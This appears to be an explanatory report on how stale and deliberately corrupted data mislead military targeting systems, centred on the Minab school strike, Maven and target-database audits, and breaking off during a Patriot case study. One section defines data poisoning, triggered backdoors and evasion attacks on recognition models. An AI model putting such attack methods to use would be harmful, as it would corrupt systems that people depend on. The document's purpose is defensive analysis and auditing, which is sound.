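# Accidental and deliberate corruption of data in military intelligence, decision-support and autonomous weapon systems

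## Military systems, their data, and two ways the data goes wrong

Armed forces use software to read intelligence, to find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to decide when to fire. The software depends on data such as lists of sites, satellite pictures, radar returns, intercepted messages and the labelled images used to train a model to recognise tanks. A *data feed* is any stream or store of data that a system relies on. A *skew* is an inaccuracy in that data, accidental or deliberate, that pushes the system's output in a particular direction. A clerk who never updated a file and an enemy who edited it can both produce a skew, and the output may look the same in both cases.

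### Three kinds of system

Intelligence analysts turn raw material into an account of what is going on, and much of their work is reading. US officials say that the Maven Smart System, a military software platform, processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Reading that much would take 12,000 people, each reading 500 pages a day. People presumably see most of those pages only as search results, translations or summaries, if at all.

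A *decision-support system* is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. Maven, which the company Palantir developed and the US government owns, is also an example. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Palantir's public demonstrations showed Maven taking in data from more than 150 sources. Its *recognition models* (trained models that detect and classify objects in images or other sensor data) put yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

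A Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, twice the January figure, and another credited the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Using one platform makes it easier to correct a mistake everywhere at once. But if the older systems kept separate data, their users have lost a way to notice when two sources disagree.

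An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can work this way. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, treat it as uncontroversial because it is defensive, fires at objects and reacts faster than a person could. They report more concern about loitering munitions, which wait over an area before they attack.

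The data an autonomous weapon needs depends on its target. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes these weapons as relying on large amounts of personal data, including biometric and social-media data. That may be true of a weapon that looks for particular people, but it hardly applies to a naval gun. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) says more generally that the data must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data for which developers built and tested the system. War makes all four requirements hard to meet, and he concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

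### One target, from collection to assessment

The data in these systems falls into four kinds. *Stored records* are entries somebody made earlier, such as coordinates, maps and phone registrations. The most important store is the *target database*, the authoritative record of sites and objects from which staff draw up strike lists. *Training data* is the examples a model learned from. *Live sensor inputs* arrive during the operation from cameras, radar or navigation receivers. The last kind is *text that a language model retrieves or writes*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate search system finds passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

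In an invented example, an army suspects that its opponent keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a river town. During *collection*, satellites photograph the roof, a drone films the yard and an antenna picks up signals from nearby phones. The target database already lists the building as a military depot, but that entry is six years old. A furniture dealer has since taken over the building, and nobody has recorded the change.

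At *identification*, a recognition model labels two lorries in the yard as military. It can do this only because somebody has already labelled many pictures of lorries. A language model translates an intercepted message, and a mistake in the translation can easily go unnoticed. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike told in six stages, the analyst cannot read the regional dialect and no translator is on duty, but the words "launching soon" in the machine translation still set off an emergency protocol.

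*Selection* puts the warehouse on a ranked list. The database entry and the lorries both raise its rank, so an analyst sees two reasons to strike. If the drone went to the warehouse because of the entry, and an analyst accepted the label "military" because the lorries stood at a depot, the same reason has been counted twice. An *independent check* does not rest on the same data as the thing it checks, so the lorries do not provide one in that case.

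At *approval*, an officer reads the case for the strike, perhaps in a summary that a language model wrote. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review the evidence and skips some of it. Tom's Hardware cites a US admiral's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that one Army corps does its targeting with roughly 20 people. If 20 people reviewed recommendations at that rate, they would have 72 seconds for each. This calculation uses Maven's maximum rate, not a measured workload, but it indicates how cursory a formal human decision might be. Haste increases *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

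During the *strike*, the weapon flies to the stored coordinates, steering by satellite navigation and perhaps by its own camera. For the *assessment*, a drone films the ruins, a model grades the damage, and somebody enters "depot destroyed" in the database. Unless a person checks what was in the rubble, that entry will seem to confirm the six-year-old mistake.

| Step | Stored records | Training data | Live sensor inputs | Language-model text |
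|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Old database entry, maps | | Satellite and drone images, phone signals | Earlier reports retrieved by a search |
| Identification | Phone registrations | Labelled pictures of vehicles | Drone video of the yard | Translated message |
| Selection | Target database, no-strike list | Past examples behind the ranking | Latest sighting of the lorries | Summary of reports |
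| Approval | Records cited in the case | | Current video, if the officer asks for it | Written case for the strike |
| Strike | Coordinates | Pictures behind the weapon's recognition model | Navigation signal, weapon's camera | |
| Assessment | Entry that staff update | Pictures of damaged buildings | Drone video of the ruins | Damage report |

### Error, shift, poisoning, evasion and spoofing

An *error*, in the accidental sense, is a wrong record, reading or output that nobody intended. The forgotten furniture dealer is one.

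*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A model trained to recognise lorries using summer photographs may perform badly in snow, even if all the photographs were genuine and correctly labelled.

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of training data, or of documents a model retrieves, to change what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term only to training data, while Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, also includes the knowledge stores a model draws on. The wider definition suits an assessor better because a forged report can mislead a language model that never trained on it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark on a vehicle's roof.

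*Evasion* means altering a trained model's input so that it makes an error, without changing its training. A paint pattern that makes a recognition model miss a rocket launcher would be evasion. *Spoofing* means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, such as a false satellite-navigation signal that draws a weapon off course.

None of these terms covers an intruder who breaks into the target database and changes a coordinate, because that attack neither poisons a training set nor fools a model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity, and they also exclude ordinary inaccuracy. An assessor who reads only the research on attacks against machine learning will therefore miss both coordinates that an intruder has changed and coordinates that are out of date.

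### Average case and worst case

An accidental error rate is an average over the cases that a system happens to meet. An attacker searches for the worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, wrote both quantities as formulas. Let *x* be an input, say a picture of a lorry, and *y* the right answer. Let *m* be the model and ℓ the loss, a number for how bad the model's answer is. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is then

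$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(m(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

In words: draw cases at random from *D*, the mix of cases that the system meets, and average the loss. With a loss of 0 or 1 this is simply the error rate. The attacker's version has a maximum inside the average:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(m(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The formula averages, over all cases, the greatest loss that an attacker can cause by changing *x* into some *x′* from the set *N(x)* of possible changes. A case counts as lost if even one possible change makes the model wrong. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines the risk the same way. Uesato and colleagues keep the changes small enough that the right answer stays the same, just as a lorry with a strip of tape on its roof is still a lorry.

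*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) calls the set of allowed changes the threat model, and an assessor's judgement goes mostly into defining it. An opponent who can only paint vehicles has a small set. The second formula describes evasion, but the same idea applies to other attacks. In data poisoning, the maximum runs over changes to the training set, which also change the model. For a database, it runs over changes to the entries that an intruder can edit.

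Suppose a recognition model is wrong on 1 input in 1,000 (an invented rate, not Maven's). Over 13,000 targets, it would make about 13 mistakes by chance, in cases nobody chose. An opponent who has found one of the bad inputs and can reproduce it may get a mistake every time. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, could then be close to 100%, while the error rate on ordinary inputs stays at 0.1%. Because this opponent picks the case as well as the change to it, the second formula, which still averages over cases, if anything understates the threat. Uesato and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the true worst case.

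An attacker who tries many alterations of a picture may find one that fools the model, even if each is unlikely to work. Suppose each alteration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, among 1,000 alterations, and above 99% among 5,000. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. An attacker who knows how the model works can also choose alterations that are more likely to work, and may need far fewer attempts.

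The expected loss is easier to measure than the maximum loss. A test on examples not used in training gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, provided that the examples resemble what the system will meet. No test does the same for the maximum, because testers can only try particular attacks, and each may miss the worst input. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation. Their stronger search reduced its accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 2 brightness levels on a scale of 255. Adding more random examples does not ensure that testers find the worst input, because altered inputs need not follow the natural distribution, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out.

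### Why the cause matters to an assessor

Assessors need to distinguish stale data from forged data because a check that finds one can miss the other. Accuracy tests on clean data are the right tool for accidental error, but according to Hershkovitz, a well-designed poisoning attack passes them because the model performs normally until the attacker's conditions arise. Conversely, checking *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and who has changed it, can expose an entry that an intruder altered but miss an accidental error. The warehouse entry would have perfect provenance. Its age would be a reason for suspicion, but only a fresh look at the building would reveal the furniture.

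Checks against attackers also produce false alarms. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a tool screening 6 million mostly harmless pages a day would wrongly flag about 60,000 of them, and somebody would have to read those or ignore them.

Accidents and attacks also differ in how likely they are to recur. An accident recurs about as often as the conditions that cause it, so past performance is some guide to the future as long as those conditions hold. An attacker, however, chooses when to repeat an attack. Because poisoned behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis, as Hershkovitz warns, a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

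The right response depends on whether the corruption was accidental or deliberate. After an accident, staff should correct the entry, look for others of the same age and, if a model was at fault, retrain it on better examples. After an attack, correcting the entry does little good while the intruder can still edit it, so staff have to cut off the feed, keep the evidence and find out what else came in by the same route. If they mistake an attack for an accident, that route stays open. If they mistake an accident for an attack, they take a working feed away from people who need it and leave other stale entries uncorrected.

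## Checking the databases behind a target list

The warehouse with the forgotten furniture dealer was fiction, but on 28 February 2026 the United States destroyed a real building whose record had gone out of date in much the same way. It was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The US target database still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. No published account suggests that anybody tampered with the entry. An auditor looking for errors of this sort can take five steps:

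1. List every database that feeds the target list, and find out which one staff follow when two of them disagree.
2. For each entry, find the date on which somebody last examined evidence about the site itself.
3. Find out who can write to the database.
4. Look for systems that hold contrary information and have no link to the database.
5. Draw a sample of entries and compare them with current imagery and public sources.

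### The strike and the evidence about it

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds during lessons on the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. The latest count is at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. It comes from WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a 5 October radio interview with Jeremy Scahill of the investigative outlet Drop Site News, who with his colleagues had spoken to teachers, parents and first responders. A Bloomberg article, which ran in The Straits Times in mid-October as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and an Amnesty International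 figure of 156 dead.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

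The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth want to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *The Straits Times*. A clause in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. Most of what outsiders know about the failures inside the military therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and *The New York Times*. Some of them may have talked to more than one outlet, so matching stories may share a source. The satellite pictures are firmer evidence because anybody can buy and check them.

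### Which database is authoritative

American target records are stored in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is the responsibility of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. The fullest public description of it is in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times in June 2026. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs".

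The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which automates more of the work, but the move is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, and MIDB is still the authority under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. When two databases overlap like this, an auditor should check whether a correction made in one reaches the other. If it does not, the target list depends on which database planners query, and they may wrongly assume that the old errors are gone from the newer system.

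According to the same doctrine, MIDB is the national database for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. Comparing a proposed target with the no-strike list is hardly an independent check if both lists come from one repository and lack the same overdue update, though an officer may believe it is one. If a school is on the target list because nobody has recorded it as a school, it will be missing from the no-strike list for the same reason.

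The US had problems with outdated targeting data before Minab. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for Syria, where the US had fought little, proved to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there. Even with new satellite images, updating the critical information took more than a year. Militaries therefore cannot count on correcting a neglected database in the weeks before a war.

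### Dating the evidence, not the signature

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in one compound. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built to separate them, according to imagery analyzed by The New York Times (2026). Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, reports that the dividing walls were complete by 2017 at the latest and describes a 2018 image with a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Pictures from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a CNN report.

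Bloomberg's sources said in June that staff had reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry in the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If a database stored only the date of the last review, this entry would have had a fairly recent date, and an audit that sorted entries by that date might have missed it.

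*The New York Times* reported, according to Bloomberg, that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated for seven years. The playground already existed seven years before the strike, in early 2019. If both reports are right, even the old images should have shown a school, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers a likely reason why reviewers missed it: unless they compared newer images with older ones, they had little cause to doubt a building they already believed to be military. An auditor should therefore collect three dates for each sampled entry: the last sign-off, the newest image the reviewer consulted, and the last time anybody compared that image with an earlier one. The gap between the sign-off and the other two dates shows how far reviewers were approving entries without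 checking recent imagery.

Three sources told CNN that US systems carried warnings marking some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of fresh verification. Straight Arrow News reported that the old intelligence was in MIDB and MARS. According to Antena 3, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the strike list, and senior commanders gave that approval. Two of CNN's sources attributed the approvals to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets and said that the approvals contributed directly to the strike on the school.

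Many of the opening targets were based on information more than ten years old, and warnings on so many of them would have given a commander little help in choosing which to hold back. An auditor therefore needs proof that the warnings exist and a record of how many each officer overrode, in how much time, and for what written reason. If officers override nearly all the warnings, the warnings no longer work as a control.

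Analysts had updated the stale records in order of danger to US forces. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's finding that they checked mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes some sense because missile launchers, unlike buildings, can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, and a mistake at a fixed site in a town is likely to kill the most civilians. It would be better to rank entries by both the threat the target poses and the harm an error would do.

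### The remark in the unlinked tool

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and commented on it in a digital intelligence tool. The analyst also told one other person, according to *The New York Times*. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Sources cited by Bloomberg in June said that at least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically lacked that link, and that the problem continues.

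Auditors usually ask who can edit a database to find out who could corrupt it, and they still need to do so. They should identify every account that can change a coordinate or a classification, including those of contractors and other software, and establish whether the system logs each change and whether a second person must confirm it. The case also raises the question of whether someone who sees a wrong entry has a way to get it changed. It is not publicly known whether the analyst in 2019 had one. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. An audit of any country's target database should ask both questions.

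These two aims conflict. If every analyst can edit the target database, corrections arrive sooner, but an intruder has many more accounts to steal. One sensible arrangement is to let many people record doubts about an entry, let only a few change it, and bar anyone from approving the target until a named person has answered the doubts. An intruder could still record false doubts about real military sites. That would slow strikes down, which is less harmful than redirecting them, and the log would show whose account was used.

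Unlinked systems take some work to find, because the people who run the main database may not know of them. An auditor can ask analysts where they write things down when they look at a picture, then search each of those places by coordinate for the sampled targets. Every unanswered remark that contradicts a target's entry counts as a finding. The April doctrine states that for targeting "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established", so there are probably more local tools than the official diagram shows.

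### Testing a sample against the outside world

The school was fairly easy to find. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes its "years-long online presence", and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. The UN mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise argues that the military clearly did not take all feasible precautions. Feasibility depends partly on time, and officials say that planners had little. But if a map and web search took ten minutes per target, 20 people could check 1,000 targets in little more than one working day.

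An auditor who cannot test every entry can test a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 entries are stale, a sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 96% chance. An auditor who tests 150 entries and finds none stale can therefore nearly rule out a stale rate of 2%, but not a rate of 1%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a stale entry on sight, which the repeated reviews at Minab make doubtful. It helps to draw a second, larger sample from the entries most likely to be wrong, which are entries with old imagery for low-priority fixed sites in towns.

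The person doing the comparison should not see the existing classification first, because somebody who reads "naval facility" and then looks at a picture tends to look for a naval facility. If they get only the coordinates and a current image and have to say what the place is, a disagreement with the database is evidence that the entry may be wrong.

Public sources carry their own risk because an opponent can edit them. It could add a false school to a public map to shield a depot, or delete a real school in the hope that its enemy bombs it and takes the blame. Public data therefore works best as a prompt for a person to look again. Bloomberg reported in June that some targeting experts have proposed an automated comparison against sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for human review. The Pentagon introduced an effort of this type the same month, using AI agents.

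### Three reviews with one blind spot

Several groups could have stopped the strike. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to Albergotti's account of usual practice, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional under doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets before the war.

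So many layers ought to catch nearly everything, and a calculation shows why they may not. All the numbers in it are illustrative. A list holds 1,000 targets, of which 2%, or 20, are stale. Three reviews follow, and each one catches 60% of stale entries and misses 40%. If the reviews are independent, an entry survives only by slipping past all three:

$$20 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 1.28$$

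Suppose a target database contains 20 errors and three reviewers check it in turn, each catching 60% of the errors still there. If their oversights are independent, about 1.3 errors remain on average. But if all three rely on the same outdated picture, they overlook the same entries. The first reviewer catches 12 errors and misses 8, and the other two miss the same 8. That leaves about six times as many errors, although every reviewer is as diligent as before.

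Real reviews probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let *b* be the share of stale entries that no reviewer can see, because the evidence is missing from everything they consult, and let *c* be the chance that one review catches any other stale entry. After *n* reviews the number left is

$$20\,\big[\,b + (1-b)(1-c)^n\,\big]$$

Each review still catches 60% overall, so (1 − *b*) × *c* = 0.6. In the middle row of the table, *b* is 20%, so *c* is 75%.

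| Stale entries left, out of 20 | 1 review | 2 reviews | 3 reviews | 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviews | 8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | almost 0 |
| One fifth of errors hidden from all | 8 | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Completely shared blind spot | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three rows start at 8 errors, so the performance of a single review doesn't show which row applies. Adding more reviews that share a blind spot catches few or no further errors. Adding one independent check with the same 60% catch rate to the bottom row would cut the 8 errors to 3.2. To place a real system in the table, an auditor can plant known stale entries in a test list, run the reviews separately and compare which of those entries each review misses.

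False alarms limit how useful these checks are. If a review wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 sound entries, staff would have to re-examine 49 sound entries along with the 12 stale ones it had caught. Staff under time pressure can come to see such a check as a waste of time.

The administration's order for an overwhelming assault on Iran shortened the time for finalising targets, according to the officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The time pressure probably also made the reviews less independent, since hurried reviewers have more reason to rely on the previous reviewer's work.

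The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff most likely to look at different evidence. Its civilian-harm teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess whether non-combatants are present. Straight Arrow News reports that Hegseth's cuts reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, although a handful of the posts were later refilled. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and officials blamed its absence on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

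### What Maven did, and the dispute over cause

Centcom staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, with its classification still uncorrected, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in earlier conflicts, and Maven did much of this work in minutes. Maven's output followed from the DIA's classification, and there is no indication in the published accounts that Maven's recognition models mistook the school for a base.

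Opinions about the cause have shifted since the spring. In March, officials who had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were responsible told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office would not comment on AI at the time and referred the question to Centcom, which declined to answer. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site that would have been on a list for years.

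By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation had cited another cause. They told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of a tool often differs from what the contract provides.

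These positions are partly compatible. The record was wrong long before Maven became central to US targeting, and people had reviewed it repeatedly without correcting it, so the former officials are right about where the error began. But Maven may still have contributed. Software can do everything its contract requires and still weaken a check if its users assume it will find a fault and stop looking for it themselves. Palantir's statement does not rule this out, and the company has an obvious interest in keeping the discussion on the data. The September sources had more direct knowledge of the investigation than Albergotti's, which is a reason to take their account of overreliance seriously. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, however, no outsider can judge how many people relied on Maven in this way or what they would otherwise have checked.

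Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more imagery and public information than people can. That is plausible if the system is set up to compare the imagery with the public information. Maven was in use before the strike, and nobody has reported that it flagged the target as doubtful, so the argument supports building such a check but gives little support to the software as it was then.

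CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts also don't fit together easily. In one, commanders overrode warnings about old data, while in the other, staff waited for Maven to warn them. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but not on Maven users' screens, or if the two outlets' sources were describing different people. An auditor can settle such a question on a live system in an afternoon by following an entry with a known warning into the planning software and checking whether the warning is still there. The auditor can just as easily ask users what they believe the software checks and compare their answers with the contract.

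After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for factors that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said they have already caught some anomalies. This account comes from one anonymous source, without figures for how many stale entries the functions miss or how many sound ones they flag. Their value will depend on the data they can access. If they compare an entry only with other information inside Maven, they will miss a remark recorded in an unlinked tool, just as earlier reviews did.

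Correcting the other entries also depends on learning from this one. Analysts finished the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes this to three sources, one of whom said that Centcom had "locked down" the investigation. Only a handful of officers received interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Even if that is right, forces kept striking Iran for months while only a small group had the most detailed account of a known data failure.

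### The same failure without AI

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had supplied the target, believing the building to be the headquarters of the FDSP, a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy.

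Tenet's testimony resembles the accounts of Minab. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) said that the agency had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting. Because of database shortcomings and procedural errors, nobody discovered that the arms agency's location was wrong or where the embassy really was. The New York Times recalled in its Minab coverage that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. Each side treated the other's work as a check, and the databases that could have exposed the mistake lacked the same information.

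The two cases call for different tests, however. The Minab entry had once been correct, and a current photograph was enough to refute it. In Belgrade, the CIA had the wrong location for its target from the start. A new photograph would have shown a large building at the coordinates but might not have shown who worked inside. The planners needed a current list of embassy addresses, or somebody who had visited the place. Auditors testing a sample should therefore check who occupies each site as well as what it looks like, using a source that had no part in creating the entry.

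The Belgrade bombing is also the best evidence that a failure like the one at Minab can happen without AI. In 1999, old maps, an unverified location and misplaced trust between agencies were enough, with a single nominated target and no software to rank it. Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's workforce was "spread thin", but he refused to offer time pressure or stretched resources as an excuse. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, promised at the same hearing that targeting procedures would change. Twenty-one years later, government auditors were still describing the deficiencies of MIDB as "long-standing".

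## Measuring unintended error in sensors and recognition models

Sensors and recognition models are harder to audit than a target database because they produce new errors as they run. A wrong database entry stays wrong until somebody corrects it, and an auditor can find the mistake by checking the site the entry describes. For sensors and models, an assessor has to estimate how often they err and which conditions raise the error rate.

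### Sources of error with no opponent

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the most common data problems in autonomous systems as data that is incomplete, poor, false or unlike the data used in development. All four can arise without anyone intending harm.

A sensor can work as designed and still misrepresent its surroundings. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran into poles and gates and drove into flooded roads. Their lidar, a laser range-finder, has blind spots for long, thin objects and cannot sense the depth of water. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, uses such cars as a stand-in for weapons because armed forces rarely publish their failures.

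Timing errors matter most when the target is fast. A radar measures where an object was at a certain moment, and software predicts where it will be next. If the clock is wrong by a hundredth of a second, the prediction for a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second is wrong by 20 metres.

Designers must decide what software should assume when data is missing. In 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car detected her and braked, but still hit her. It had no sensors covering the space underneath it, so its software stopped registering her once she was there, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. The accelerometers had recorded a collision, according to Cummings, but the software did not use this information when planning its next move.

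People can also introduce errors before the system is used, when they gather and label the examples. Kostopoulos (2019) argues in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that data is not a neutral collection of facts, because people decide what to collect, what to keep and how to organise it. If the instructions tell annotators to label every green lorry "military", the model will learn that rule. Incentives also affect how accurately people enter data. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, advises leaders to ask whether units gain anything by entering data accurately or treat it as a low-priority chore. It cites the body counts of the Vietnam War as an example of data affected by such incentives reaching the highest levels of government.

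Good military training examples are also scarce. "Even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data," an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2017). Much real military data is classified, and there may be too little of it to train a model. Developers may therefore have to use simulated data, which may not represent the real world accurately, as a NATO research centre warned in a report excerpted in ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data*. A simulated tank might have no mud on it, no missing side skirts and no fuel drums strapped to the back. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) adds that military training data can over-represent certain regions. A model trained on images of thousands of lorries from one country may not recognise the vehicles farmers drive in another.

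Developers can collect more labels from users. The US National Security Agency let analysts mark each output of its models with a thumbs up or down, and its research director told an AI conference in November 2017 that this made the models more accurate over time. It probably does if the analysts look carefully, but if they tend to accept whatever the model proposes, they will label its mistakes as correct and training on those labels will reinforce them.

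Distribution shift can cause errors even when training data is carefully labelled. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical camera that was trained in the desert glare of a New Mexico test range and misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Snow and forest also obscure the outlines of objects. Few training sets cover combat damage, such as tanks without turrets, buildings with missing walls or a cracked lens on the sensor itself. These conditions can cause errors even if an opponent does not use camouflage or decoys, though an opponent may well use them.

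### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriots, American missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles, was guarding the air base but never engaged the Scud. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a rounding error. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives enough figures to redo the calculation.

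After the Patriot first detected a possible Scud, its software calculated a *range gate*, the region of sky where the object should appear next if it was a Scud. The radar then ignored everything outside that region. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, and the time came from an internal clock that counted tenths of a second in whole numbers.

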